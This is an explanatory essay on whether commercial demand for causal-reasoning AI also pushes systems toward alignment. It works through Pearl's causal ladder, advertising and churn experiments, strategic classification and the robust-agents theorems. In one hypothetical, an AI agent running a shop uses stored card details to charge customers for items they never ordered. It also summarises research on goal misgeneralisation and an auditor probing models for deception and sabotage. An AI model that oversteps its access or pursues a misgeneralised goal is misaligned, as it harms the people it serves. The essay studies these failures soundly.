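# Economic incentives for AI that reasons about causes and counterfactuals, and whether they serve safety

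## Causal reasoning, alignment, and the argument that markets will favour both

Causal reasoning means working out what influences what, and using that knowledge to predict the result of an action or explain a past event. An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. Alignment is separate from capability, so a highly capable system can be badly aligned, and a well-aligned one can be of little use.

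Some researchers and company executives hope that ordinary commerce will improve both causal reasoning and alignment in AI. Businesses want AI that keeps working when prices, customers or regulations change. On this view, such AI has to understand causes, because patterns learned from old data stop holding when circumstances change. A system that understands the effects of its actions should also be easier to align with its users' intentions. If this is right, competition for customers will do much to make AI safe.

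### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level is association, such as whether headaches pass more often in people who took an aspirin. The second is intervention, such as whether a person's headache will pass if they take an aspirin now. The highest is counterfactuals, which concern a particular case and an alternative that never happened, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

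Pearl's notation separates the lower two. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where someone observes that X has the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x from outside. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. Selecting the days when it ran for ten minutes therefore also selects certain seasons, with their typical rainfall, and rain makes the pavement slippery too. If someone instead sets the sprinkler to ten minutes by hand, its running time no longer depends on the season and so is no longer associated with rainfall.

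A simple shop example shows how much a correlation can differ from a causal effect. Suppose sunshine leads people to wear shorts and buy ice cream, but wearing shorts has no effect on whether they buy ice cream. The sun shines on 80% of days. On sunny days, 90% of customers wear shorts and 70% buy ice cream. On other days, 10% wear shorts and 10% buy ice cream. Once we know the weather, a customer's clothes don't help us predict whether they will buy ice cream.

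Overall, 74% of customers wear shorts (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Nearly all of those people, 97%, are in the shop on a sunny day (0.72 ÷ 0.74), so

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.973 × 0.7 + 0.027 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68.

Of the customers without shorts, only 31% are there on a sunny day, which gives

P(ice cream | no shorts) = 0.308 × 0.7 + 0.692 × 0.1 ≈ 0.28.

The 40-point gap is real, and for guessing who is about to buy an ice cream it is useful. Now let the shop hand out shorts to everybody. Before the giveaway, the probability of any combination of weather, clothes and purchase was P(sun) × P(shorts | sun) × P(ice cream | sun), with the matching terms for days without sun. The giveaway deletes the middle factor, since the weather no longer decides who wears shorts, and leaves the other two alone:

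P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

Taking away everybody's shorts gives the same result, 58%. A shopkeeper who thinks the shorts cause the gap would expect about 400 extra sales from giving shorts to 1,000 customers who arrived in trousers. He would get no extra sales and would still have to pay for the shorts.

Answering counterfactual questions requires still more information. Suppose a customer bought an ice cream on a sunny afternoon. Would she have bought one had it been cloudy? We can't tell even if we know exactly what percentage of customers buy in each kind of weather (70% when it is sunny and 10% when it is cloudy). Perhaps everyone who buys in cloudy weather would also buy in sunny weather, in which case one in seven of the sunny-day buyers (0.1 ÷ 0.7, about 14%) would have bought regardless. Or perhaps the cloudy-day buyers would buy only in cloudy weather,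 in which case none of the sunny-day buyers would have. No experiment on the weather, however large, could decide between these possibilities, because nobody can observe the same customer on the same afternoon in both kinds of weather. The answer therefore requires an assumption about how individual customers respond to the weather.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that Pearl's upper two levels are not really distinct, since defining an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. Pearl replied that the levels differ strongly in a technical sense. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023), a logic paper, recounts this exchange, agrees with Maudlin that the boundary is questionable, and proposes a different hierarchy with a narrower middle level. The one-in-seven puzzle suggests that some difference survives wherever the boundary is drawn. The dispute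 matters little for commercial purposes, because most business decisions depend on interventions. The shopkeeper lacked a causal model (a description of which things influence which) good enough to predict what happens when someone changes one of those things from outside.

### When conditions change

The same shop now opens a branch in a less sunny town, where the sun shines on only 20% of days. People there respond to sunshine exactly as people in the first town do.

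| Share of customers who buy ice cream | Sun on 80% of days | Sun on 20% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Among those seen wearing shorts | 68% | 52% |
| Among those seen without shorts | 28% | 12% |
| If the shop gives everyone shorts | 58% | 22% |
| If the shop takes everyone's shorts away | 58% | 22% |

Machine-learning researchers call this a distribution shift, which means that people use a system in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. The link between shorts and ice cream is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts well in the training data but doesn't reflect a cause, so it can fail when conditions change. A forecasting system that had learned to predict a sale to 68% of people in shorts would order too much stock for the new branch. Kaddour and colleagues list large drops in performance under distribution shift first among the problems with machine learning in real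 use.

New data corrects predictions more easily than it corrects decisions. If the shopkeeper collects data in the new town and refits the model, the forecast is corrected to 52%. But the gap between people with and without shorts is still 40 points, so the shopkeeper is still tempted to buy shorts for the giveaway.

A causal description also needs fewer changes when the shop moves. A description that starts from the clothes can reproduce every frequency observed at the original shop: 74% of customers wear shorts, 97% of people in shorts are there on a sunny day, and so on. But after the move, the 74% becomes 26%, the 97% becomes 69%, and the percentage of people without shorts who are there on a sunny day changes too. In the causal description, only the share of sunny days changes. Someone still has to find out what that share is in the new town, because it can't be worked out from the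 fact that sunshine increases ice cream sales.

### Failing to know how, and aiming at the wrong thing

Suppose an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, runs the shop and is told to sell ice cream to people who want some. If it hands out shorts, it has failed in ability, because it has the right goal but is wrong about what its actions do.

Now suppose that throughout its training the agent sold ice creams only to people who had asked for one. Making money and giving customers what they wanted always led to the same sales, so training could have instilled either goal. Later the agent gains access to stored card details and starts charging people for ice creams they never ordered. It understands cause and effect very well, since charging a card does raise takings, but it is pursuing the wrong goal.

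*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the two failures capability misgeneralisation, in which a system acts incompetently in new conditions, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. Its example of goal misgeneralisation is a game-playing agent that was meant to open boxes with keys but, under test conditions, kept skilfully collecting keys even when most of them had no box left to open. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, including an agent that could still get through the levels of a game but no longer pursued the goal of collecting the coins in them.

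The line between capability failures and goal misgeneralization is less clear than the names suggest. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) sets a stricter test: in the new setting, the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other one. If the system could not have achieved the intended goal, the failure is one of capability. The paper also acknowledges that "capability" is quite hard to define in a neural network, so some real incidents will be hard to classify.

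The distinction still matters a great deal for the market argument, because the remedies differ. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a better internal model of what follows from each action would probably reduce failures of ability, whereas measures that normally help a system generalise may do nothing to correct a wrong goal, or may make matters worse. For example, if the agent with the card details is taught more about how customers behave, it will learn which of them never check their statements. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that an agent capably pursuing the wrong goal is more dangerous than a confused one, because it can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while the confused agent mostly fails to do anything useful.

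### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the hope about markets runs as follows.

1. Buyers pay for good decisions under changed conditions.
2. Systems that deliver such decisions must learn causal models.
3. Better causal understanding reduces alignment failures.
4. No stronger commercial force pushes the other way while it matters.

Therefore competition among sellers of AI will make AI systems better aligned over the period that matters.

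Each premise is nearly certain in a weak form, but the conclusion needs a stronger one. Buyers do like decisions that hold up, but this will steer the industry only if they pay enough extra to change what developers build and can recognise the better product. The shopkeeper who gives away shorts to sell ice cream may never be able to recognise it. Unless he withholds shorts from some people and compares how much ice cream each group buys, he will see plenty of people in shorts buying ice cream and conclude that the giveaway worked.

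Causal models plainly help, but they may not be strictly necessary. If a seller can satisfy customers by refitting a correlational system every month, or by leaving judgements about cause to the customer's own staff, then the money will go to those products and the market won't push sellers to build causal models. The best support for the premise that causal models are necessary is a set of theorems showing that, under certain conditions, an agent that copes with enough different distribution shifts must have learned one. That model can be encoded in the weights of a neural network rather than in an explicit diagram, in which case nobody may be able to read it.

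The ambiguity matters most in the premise about alignment failures. Better causal understanding surely reduces failures that come from misjudging what an action will do. But the conclusion requires fewer failures overall, weighted by harm, including those that come from wrong goals. That could follow if either mistakes about cause and effect account for most of the danger, or wrong goals often result from causal confusion, as when a system learns to pursue something that always accompanied the intended goal in training. The second possibility deserves to be taken seriously, but it concerns how a system acquires its goals during training, and a system can gain excellent causal knowledge after its goals are fixed.

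The last premise is that the commercial incentive for alignment is stronger, on balance, than other commercial pressures, such as those to release early, cut prices or hold users' attention. This must remain true until the stakes are no longer high or some other safeguard has taken over. If it holds for only five years, it will not protect against dangerous systems that arrive in the sixth.

The premises may also refer to different kinds of causal knowledge. The market pays for causal models of customers, supply chains, diseases and software. Keeping a system to its users' intentions may require causal knowledge of other things, such as what people would object to if they understood it, or how the system's presence affects the people who rely on it. If "causal model" means the first kind of knowledge in the premise about what systems must learn and the second kind in the premise about alignment,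 the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument also depends on all four premises, so someone who gave each an independent 80% chance of being true in its strong form should put only about 41% on all four being true. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

The argument that markets will favour both causal reasoning and alignment could hold for a time without holding forever. The alignment window is the period in which commercial pressure for more capable systems also reduces alignment failures. It closes when further capability stops reducing failures, or when the most profitable kind of capability adds to them. Both the harm and the frequency of failures matter. If a product makes half as many small mistakes as its predecessor but also makes one new mistake that ruins somebody, it is not obviously an improvement. The useful dispute is over how long the window will last and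 what would close it.

### Where the argument comes from

No single author seems to have put forward all four premises together. They come from separate discussions, and the pieces do not fit perfectly.

The link between powerful AI and causal models comes from a 2022 essay, Hobbhahn and Seiler's *Causality, Transformative AI and alignment*, which argued that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, plausibly needs causal models of the world. One reason it gives is that causal models need less data. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no variables takes more than a million numbers, while four separate groups of five variables take 124. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the saving comes from having few connections between variables, and a model with its causal arrows pointing the wrong way can also have few connections. Kaddour and colleagues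 give an example in which reversing the arrows leaves all the statistical independences intact. The essay's other reason is better. Causal models guide action because they show a decision-maker which actions have which effects.

Hobbhahn and Seiler posed the question of whether any of this makes AI safe as a research question and did not claim that it does. They also worried that, because people tend to see causes where there are none, a system trained on human writing might acquire the causal model "of a political pundit rather than a scientist". Buyers might still want such a system, since pundits find plenty of customers.

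In the same year, the machine-learning researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that training on fixed data may leave even very large models confused about causes. They considered the objection that this is a capability problem, so mainstream research will solve it for its own reasons, which is a version of the market argument. They answered that many powerful capabilities might be achievable without proper causal understanding, and that mainstream researchers might pursue those instead. They also pointed out that a fix could change the systems so much that alignment research on today's models would no longer apply.

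Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, expressed a similar hope in 2023 without mentioning causal models. He argued that a company that wants to win the race to build advanced AI needs to solve alignment, because governments, boards and the public will not let it deploy a system that might run out of control. Even if this became a serious barrier in only half of possible futures, he reasoned, a convincing solution would be worth a great deal of money. His argument could hold even if everything said above about causes is wrong. Its own weakness is that deployment depends on a consensus that the system is safe, and a company can obtain that consensus without making the system safe. Aschenbrenner also thought that nobody was on track to solve the problem, so he saw the incentive as a reason to invest more, not as assurance that the work would get done.

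AI companies also argue that markets reward safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that the firm had found "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses buy, saying that "businesses value trust and reliability." A manager at the software firm Salesforce offered some support for this, reporting that its clients in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought its model more secure. But Kahn also attributes Anthropic's success with business customers largely to better performance at tasks they care about, especially coding, so it is impossible to tell from the sales figures how much anyone paid for safety itself.

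Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister and co-founder, made the same case to business students, telling them it is "really good for business to be safe" (The Stanford Daily, *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, 2026). She admitted to a tension over the pace of deployment, since customers want new models at once and Anthropic had just delayed its most capable one over cybersecurity concerns. The delay is some evidence that companies will forgo sales for a while, but it is also a small example of commercial pressure working against safety.

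Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, argues from recent results that competition to release models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that draws a model into realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. A second model then scores the exchange. Over 2025, misalignment scores fell sharply at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI while capabilities rose, though he notes that xAI was an exception. This pattern is consistent with an open alignment window, but the evidence covers only failures that such an auditor can provoke, and Rinehart grants that nothing guarantees the trend will continue at the next order of magnitude of capability.

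Claims like these are often called "alignment by default", a phrase that a 2026 forum post splits into three cases. Default techniques would suffice if the ordinary ways of training and deploying AI produced aligned systems without special methods. Default markets would suffice if techniques fell short but companies competing to sell reliable, harmless products closed the gap. Default government would suffice if familiar tools such as liability law, safety standards and audits did the rest. The post gives these cases rough credences of 15%, 30% and 20%, and leaves 35% for the case where the world needs something more unusual. Since the four figures add up to 100%, they are most naturally read as probabilities of separate outcomes, which puts the chance of getting by without government at 45%.

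The split helps to classify people's views. agarriga's essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* belongs mostly under techniques, because agarriga is "fairly convinced", from the record of language models so far, that training is already producing systems that try to do what people intend. Aschenbrenner relies on government and public opinion as well as customers. The four-premise argument is a claim about markets, and it drew the sharpest disagreement in the replies to the forum post. One reader could not see why customer preference should add twice as much as researchers' own wish not to be killed by what they build. Another replied that markets do not reward harmless products at all, but that regulation does.

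## What buyers gain from causal knowledge, and when correlations are enough

According to the first premise of the market argument, buyers pay for good decisions under changed conditions. How much causal knowledge is worth to them has a fairly exact answer. Suppose a firm must choose an action, such as whether to run an advertisement, and wants the highest profit π. If it relies on correlations, it picks the action that went with the highest profit in its records. If it knows the effects of its actions, it picks the one that would bring the highest profit once taken. Call these choices a_corr and a_cause. The value of the causal knowledge is

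V = E[π | do(a_cause)] − E[π | do(a_corr)],

where E means the expected value. Both terms contain a do, because the firm earns what its action brings about, whatever its records led it to expect. If both methods recommend the same action, V is zero, even if the correlation is badly wrong about the size of the effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, use the same kind of difference, under the name "regret", to judge rules for deciding which customers should get an offer.

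Suppose a retailer's offers cost $1 each and it earns $100 on every extra sale. An offer pays for itself if it raises the chance of a purchase by more than one percentage point. From its records, the retailer estimates an increase of 12 points, but that figure is high mostly because it has been sending offers to its keenest customers. If the true increase is 3 points, it should send the offers anyway, and learning the truth earns it nothing. If the true increase is half a point, a million offers would cost $1 million and bring in $500,000, so learning this beforehand would save $500,000. If the retailer gives the half-point case a 10% chance and the 3-point case 90%, it should pay at most $50,000 for an experiment that would settle the question.

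### Two cases where the correlation misled

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes a case where V was very large. eBay paid search engines to show its ads beside the ordinary results. In 2012 it stopped buying ads on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine for searches that contained its own name, and kept buying them on Google for comparison. Clicks on the free links replaced 99.5% of the ad clicks it lost.

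The second experiment covered searches that did not name eBay, such as searches for a product. eBay switched off these advertisements on Google for about two months in roughly 30% of the 210 media markets in the United States, and compared sales there with sales in similar markets where the advertisements continued. The advertisements raised sales by an estimated 0.66%, too little to distinguish from no effect. By the paper's figures, they brought in about $19 million of revenue for $51 million of spending, a return of −63%. A simple correlation between spending and sales had implied a return of 4,173%, and adjusting for differences between markets and between days lowered that estimate only to 1,632%.

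The correlation was so misleading because eBay's ad spending rose whenever more people were searching for things to buy, and many of them would have bought from eBay anyway. Frequent customers accounted for most of the spending. The ads did bring in some new and occasional buyers, so the right response was to advertise more narrowly.

Firms that try to keep their customers can make a similar mistake. Many estimate which customers are most likely to leave and send them an offer, but profit depends on which customers the offer would persuade to stay. The marketing researcher Eva Ascarza compared these two ways of choosing customers at a North American membership organisation, which added a gift to its renewal letter, and at a Middle Eastern mobile phone company, which texted customers an offer of extra credit. Her method makes the offer to randomly chosen customers in a pilot, then uses the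 results to train a model to predict which kinds of customers respond. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing customers by responsiveness instead of risk of leaving cut the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points.

Contacting the customers most likely to leave has sometimes driven more of them away. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports another field experiment, in which a service encouraged customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of those who received no recommendation.

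Cases like these get published partly because they are surprising, so they are a poor guide to how often V is large. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) provides better evidence, from 2,226 randomised advertising experiments at Meta. It compares each experiment's result with last-click attribution, a common industry measure that credits a purchase to an advertisement if the buyer clicked on it within the previous seven days. Last-click attribution accounted for only 19% of the variation in effect between campaigns. In travel, about half the purchases it credited to advertisements would have happened without them.

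But an advertiser who only wanted to know whether a campaign had been worth its cost would usually have reached the same conclusion from last-click attribution as from an experiment. The conclusions differed in 12–20% of campaigns, depending on which kind of purchase or visit counted and how demanding the advertiser was. In most of those cases, a campaign that had failed looked successful under last-click attribution. Gordon and colleagues could not estimate how much the errors cost, and a few as expensive as eBay's could outweigh many correct decisions.

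### When a buyer can do without a causal model

A buyer who only needs a forecast can rely on correlations, provided that acting on the forecast doesn't change the outcome it predicts. Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of hospital discharge in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*. Sending a patient home typically doesn't change the course of the disease, so a good prediction of that course may be all the hospital needs.

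Correlations can also be good enough for choosing interventions. Fernández-Loría and Provost show this with data on 14 million people from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown an ad to 85% of them, chosen at random. They trained one model to predict how much the ad would raise each person's chance of buying, and a second, non-causal model on the remaining 15% to predict only who would buy without seeing the ad. Targeting people with the non-causal model led to at least as many purchases for any number of people reached.

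A causal model calculates an effect as the difference between two quantities, each estimated from noisy data. If the effect is small, the noise can misrank more people than a non-causal model's bias does. A non-causal model works when the people most likely to buy are also the ones an advertisement influences most. Ascarza's results suggest that this fails for customers who are about to leave. A firm can't tell from its ordinary records which situation it is in, and it took a randomised experiment to establish that Criteo's advertisers could do without a causal model. But checking a model this way takes far less data than training a causal one. Fernández-Loría and Provost report that data-savvy firms routinely run experiments to evaluate their targeting, but very few build causal models to choose whom to target.

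When conditions change, a firm can often retrain its model. Suppose conditions shift once a month, and each shift costs the firm $2,000 a day until it notices, which takes three days. Retraining then costs $5,000. Over a year the firm loses 12 × (3 × $2,000 + $5,000) = $132,000, so it should pay no more than that per year for a causal model that would keep working without retraining. That limit falls as retraining gets cheaper and monitoring gets faster.

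Retraining comes too late when a mistake can't be undone, and it corrects only errors that show up in new data. eBay could have refitted its estimate every night without finding its error, because each day's records contained the same shoppers, searching and buying at the same time. As with the shorts and the ice cream, new observations improve the forecast but not the decision.

A fresh experiment does correct a decision, and Gordon and colleagues propose a way to get more from a limited number of experiments. Their system learns from past experiments to predict the effects of campaigns that were never tested this way. It uses anything that correlates with a large effect, including last-click counts, and is not a causal model in the sense used here. Hidden influences that would distort an ordinary causal estimate help it, provided they show up in the data. The system accounts for 88% of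 the variation between campaigns and lowers the share of wrong verdicts to 8–12%.

Its weakness is distribution shift. On campaigns from 2020, it accounted for 81% of the variation when trained on other campaigns from that year, but only 60% when trained on those from 2019. Gordon and colleagues recommend continually adding recent experiments to the training data. An advertising platform can therefore cope with changing conditions by paying for a steady supply of experiments, without a model that could have predicted the change.

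Some buyers lose little by relying on correlations. Kern and colleagues consider causal methods beneficial but often not strictly necessary for music recommendations and personalised marketing offers, where mistakes do little harm, though they note that Spotify uses them widely for business reasons. They consider a causal approach generally mandatory for medical treatment and self-driving vehicles. They also warn that it can do harm when its assumptions are guesswork, because it gives decision-makers undue confidence. High-stakes settings are a problem for the market argument because experiments there are most often impractical or unethical, so the buyers with the most to gain from a better causal model may also have the most trouble recognising one.

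### What firms are paying for

Recent deals suggest that firms will pay a good deal to learn the effects of their actions. In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests, experiments that show different versions of a product to different users at random. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Buy Product Testing Startup Statsig for $1.1 Billion* (2025) describes it as an all-stock deal and one of the largest acquisitions in OpenAI's history. OpenAI was already a customer, and in OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* it credited the platform with a central role in how it releases products and learns from them. Gordon and colleagues report that Amazon's advertising business has a version of their method in production, and that Meta developed something similar independently. (Moakler works at Meta, and the other two also hold positions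 at Amazon.)

Specialised causal AI attracts much smaller sums. The German company kausable raised €12 million in July 2026, after about €1.5 million in an earlier round. According to Tech.eu's *kausable raises €12M to rethink how AI learns* (2026), the company trains a model once on abstract structures of cause and effect, and the model then learns new tasks from a handful of examples. The company pitches this as a way to avoid constant, costly retraining. Its business plan relies on the first premise, but the investment is a bet on future demand and weak evidence of what customers pay now. The price of an established company is also not directly comparable with a start-up's first large investment, though that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of roughly eighty to one.

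Other firms sell causal measurement as one part of a broader product. JustAI (2026), which raised $17 million in June, offers marketing departments a set of AI agents that plan campaigns, write messages and choose who receives them. Another agent continuously measures lift, the extra sales or sign-ups that a campaign causes. The company says its recurring revenue grew fivefold this year but does not give the amount.

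The evidence is thin, but it suggests that most of the money goes to experiments and to general systems used alongside experiments. An A/B test finds the better version of a web page even if the designer only guessed at what customers wanted, so a firm that tests everything can buy an AI model with a weak grasp of causes and use the tests to catch its mistakes. This supports the premise that buyers value good decisions, but it gives developers less reason to build causal understanding into the model itself. The tests also select for whatever the firm chooses to measure, which matters a great deal when a product earns money by influencing its users.

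### A lender and its applicants

Even if a buyer pays for causal knowledge, the people affected by its decisions may not benefit. Computer scientists have studied a simple version of this problem, called strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour in response to the rule used to judge them.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on their income and their educational certificates. A higher income helps people repay. Certificates only correlate with repayment, because people from well-off families tend to have more of them and also have relatives who help out in a bad month. An applicant just below the cutoff can find better-paid work, which raises both the score and the chance of repaying, or buy a cheap online certificate, which raises only the score. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call the first response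 improvement and the second gaming. By their definition, a scoring rule encourages improvement if the average outcome rises after people respond to the rule, and gaming otherwise.

They prove that a general method for finding rules that encourage improvement would also reveal the direction of causation. Suppose we know that A and B are directly linked, but not which causes the other. We use the method to look for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. If A causes B, such a rule exists and the method must find it. If B causes A, changing A does nothing for B, and the method must report failure. Repeating this test for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram, which observational data alone generally can't provide. The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause would raise the effect, which holds for a large class of causal models.

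The theorem concerns a method that works for any outcome and any costs, so a bank could still find a good rule by luck. Miller and colleagues also show that a rule can encourage improvement while using only a non-causal feature. For example, a bank might score people on whether they pay their phone bills on time, which does not in itself help them repay a loan. If the easiest way to pay bills on time is to get their finances in order, the rule will still produce better borrowers.

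*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) examines the bank's own interest in causal features. Its first result covers cases where a hidden factor, such as family support, affects repayment only within a limited range. Suppose people with family support repay if they earn at least $30,000, and people without it repay if they earn at least $40,000. The bank can't see who has support, so it can't tell who will repay among those earning between $30,000 and $40,000. Now suppose the bank ignores certificates and sets the cutoff at $40,000, and applicants are able and willing to raise their income by up to $10,000 to get a loan. Everyone in the uncertain range then raises their income to $40,000 and repays. Those who stay below $30,000 would have defaulted, so the bank makes no mistakes. It also makes none if applicants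 are willing to raise their income by more than $10,000.

If applicants will raise their income by only $5,000, the bank wrongly turns away people earning between $30,000 and $35,000 who have family support. In simulations, Góis and colleagues found that the most accurate rule gave some weight to the non-causal feature when applicants would make only a small effort, and that this weight fell to zero as the effort they would make increased. A bank whose applicants hardly respond to its rule therefore has a commercial reason to keep using the spurious correlation.

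Their second result drops the assumption of a limited range and lets repayment depend partly on chance. They prove that if a bank trains its model on records from before anyone responded to the new rule, the prediction error has an upper limit as long as the model uses only causal features. No such limit exists for a model that uses all the features, because applicants can change the non-causal ones and so break their link with repayment. But certificates carry some information about family support, so a model that ignores them will predict less well if nobody changes their behaviour. A bank that expects little change may reasonably use all the features anyway.

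Góis and colleagues then ask whether applicants gain when a bank that had ignored their responses starts to anticipate them. (This is the "alignment" of their title, between bank and applicants.) If applicants care only about getting the loan, the answer under their assumptions is no, because the new rule is stricter. If a loan they can't repay also hurts them, they can gain on average, but only if that harm exceeds

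The numerator of the ratio is the extra effort plus the product of the value of a loan and the share of people who lose approval. The denominator is the share who stop gaming and improve plus the share who no longer get a loan they would have defaulted on.

Here the extra effort is an average over all applicants, and some of the people who lose approval would have repaid. Suppose a loan is worth 10 units to an applicant and the average extra effort is 0.5. Under the new rule, 20% of applicants switch from gaming to improvement, 10% no longer get a loan they would have defaulted on, and 5% lose one they would have repaid. Applicants as a group are better off if a default costs the borrower more than (0.5 + 10 × 0.15) ÷ 0.30, or about 6.7 units, which is two-thirds of the loan's value to them.

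If better-paid work is scarce and only 2% manage to improve, with the other figures unchanged, the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 0.12, or about 16.7. The change then makes applicants worse off unless a default costs them far more than the loan was worth. The bank makes the change in either case, because it gains from fewer errors whatever a default costs the borrower.

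## Why coping with changed conditions requires a causal model

Many of the firms described so far managed without a causal model because they could run an experiment or refit a forecast when conditions changed. The second premise of the market argument concerns systems that must decide well after a change without doing either. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that any system that can do this across a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. The proof uses only the system's decisions, so it applies regardless of how the system was built or trained.

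### The task and the three theorems

Richens and Everitt describe an environment as a set of variables, such as the weather and what a customer wants to eat. A diagram G has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Each variable V has a table of probabilities P(v | pa), where pa stands for the values of V's direct causes. The diagram and the tables are enough to predict the effect of any intervention.

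An agent observes some of these variables and makes one decision. Its utility U, such as the day's profit, depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The agent's regret δ is the average utility it loses by not following the best possible policy:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy].

Conditions change through local interventions, written do(V = f(V)), which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Fixing the temperature at 20 degrees and raising it 10 degrees above what it would have been are both local interventions. A mixture applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. A shift can also remove some of the agent's observations, as a broken sensor would. The agent learns which shift has occurred and must act without retraining.

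The first theorem covers perfect agents, which follow the best policy π*(σ) under every shift σ. For almost all decision tasks, the policies π*(σ) for all mixtures of local interventions, taken together, determine G and P for all the variables that influence utility, directly or indirectly. The exceptions are finely balanced cases. For example, a variable that changes how much profit varies from day to day, but never its average, has no effect on the best decision, so it can't be inferred from decisions. The theorem also assumes that no single action is best in every environment, because an agent could then always take that action without knowing anything about its environment.

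The second theorem allows for mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, its decisions determine an approximate model P′ with

|P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The approximate diagram may leave out weak arrows. The third theorem runs the other way: a causal model with errors of at most ε is enough to find policies whose regret grows in proportion to ε, whatever the utility function.

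### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof works like a series of bets. Suppose the shop also sells soup. An AI agent must prepare one item before each customer arrives, without seeing the weather, and earns $1 if the customer wants that item. On sunny days 70% of customers want ice cream, on other days 10% do, and everyone else wants soup. We know how the agent is paid but not how the weather affects what customers want. We can only announce shifts and watch what the agent prepares.

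First we make it sunny. The agent prepares ice cream, which tells us only that more than half of customers want it. To find the exact share, we add an intervention that makes the customer want soup regardless of the weather. We tell the agent that the sunshine will happen with probability q and the craving for soup with probability 1 − q. Ice cream then earns more than soup by

q × (0.70 − 0.30) − (1 − q) × 1 = 1.4q − 1 dollars,

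so as q rises the agent switches from soup to ice cream at q = 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.714. If p is the share of customers who want ice cream in sunshine, the switch comes where 2pq = 1. Having seen it at 0.714, we conclude that p is 70%.

Next we take the sun away. The agent now prefers soup, so we mix in an intervention that makes the customer want ice cream, and the switch comes at 0.556. This means 90% of customers want soup and 10% want ice cream. In the sun, 70% wanted ice cream, so the weather influences what customers want. Finally we leave the weather alone and mix in the craving for soup again. The switch comes at 0.862, so 58% of customers want ice cream on a typical day. If s is the share of sunny days, 0.7s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.58, which gives s = 80%. We have now recovered the whole causal model from the agent's choices between ice cream and soup.

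Larger diagrams require repeating the same procedure backwards from the utility. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To control its utility despite disturbances, an agent must know how the direct causes of utility affect it, then how their own causes affect them, and so on up the chain.

An imperfect agent's switching points give only a range for each probability. If we allow the agent a regret of 5 cents per customer, it can prepare either item whenever the two earn within 5 cents of each other. In the sunshine test it could switch anywhere between q = 0.679 and q = 0.75, so we would know only that p is between 67% and 74%. With a regret of 1 cent, the range narrows to 69.3% to 70.7%. If sunshine changed appetites by only a couple of points, the 5-cent agent might not have learned this effect at all. Richens and Everitt tested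 the procedure on 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables and showed that it can recover the causal model from imperfect agents too.

The theorems are less trivial than they may look, because the agent's decisions respond only to utility, yet they reveal how variables that the agent never observes affect one another. But the theorems also assume that the agent copes with so many shifts, which is demanding. A sceptic could object that this makes them close to circular, because an agent that responds correctly to every intervention obviously knows about interventions.

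The theorems also don't guarantee that training can produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if a system predicts one variable from another, such as a disease from a symptom, it must know which one causes the other in order to cope with shifts in both. Observational records alone generally can't show that, so the developer needs experiments, data from changed settings or additional assumptions. Buyers may therefore be willing to pay for robustness that no developer can yet supply.

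If a firm retrains its system on new data after every shift, no single version of the product has to contain the causal model. The theorems then apply to the whole process, so the original data and the data from all the new settings must together be enough to work out the model.

### Agents that can reach many goals

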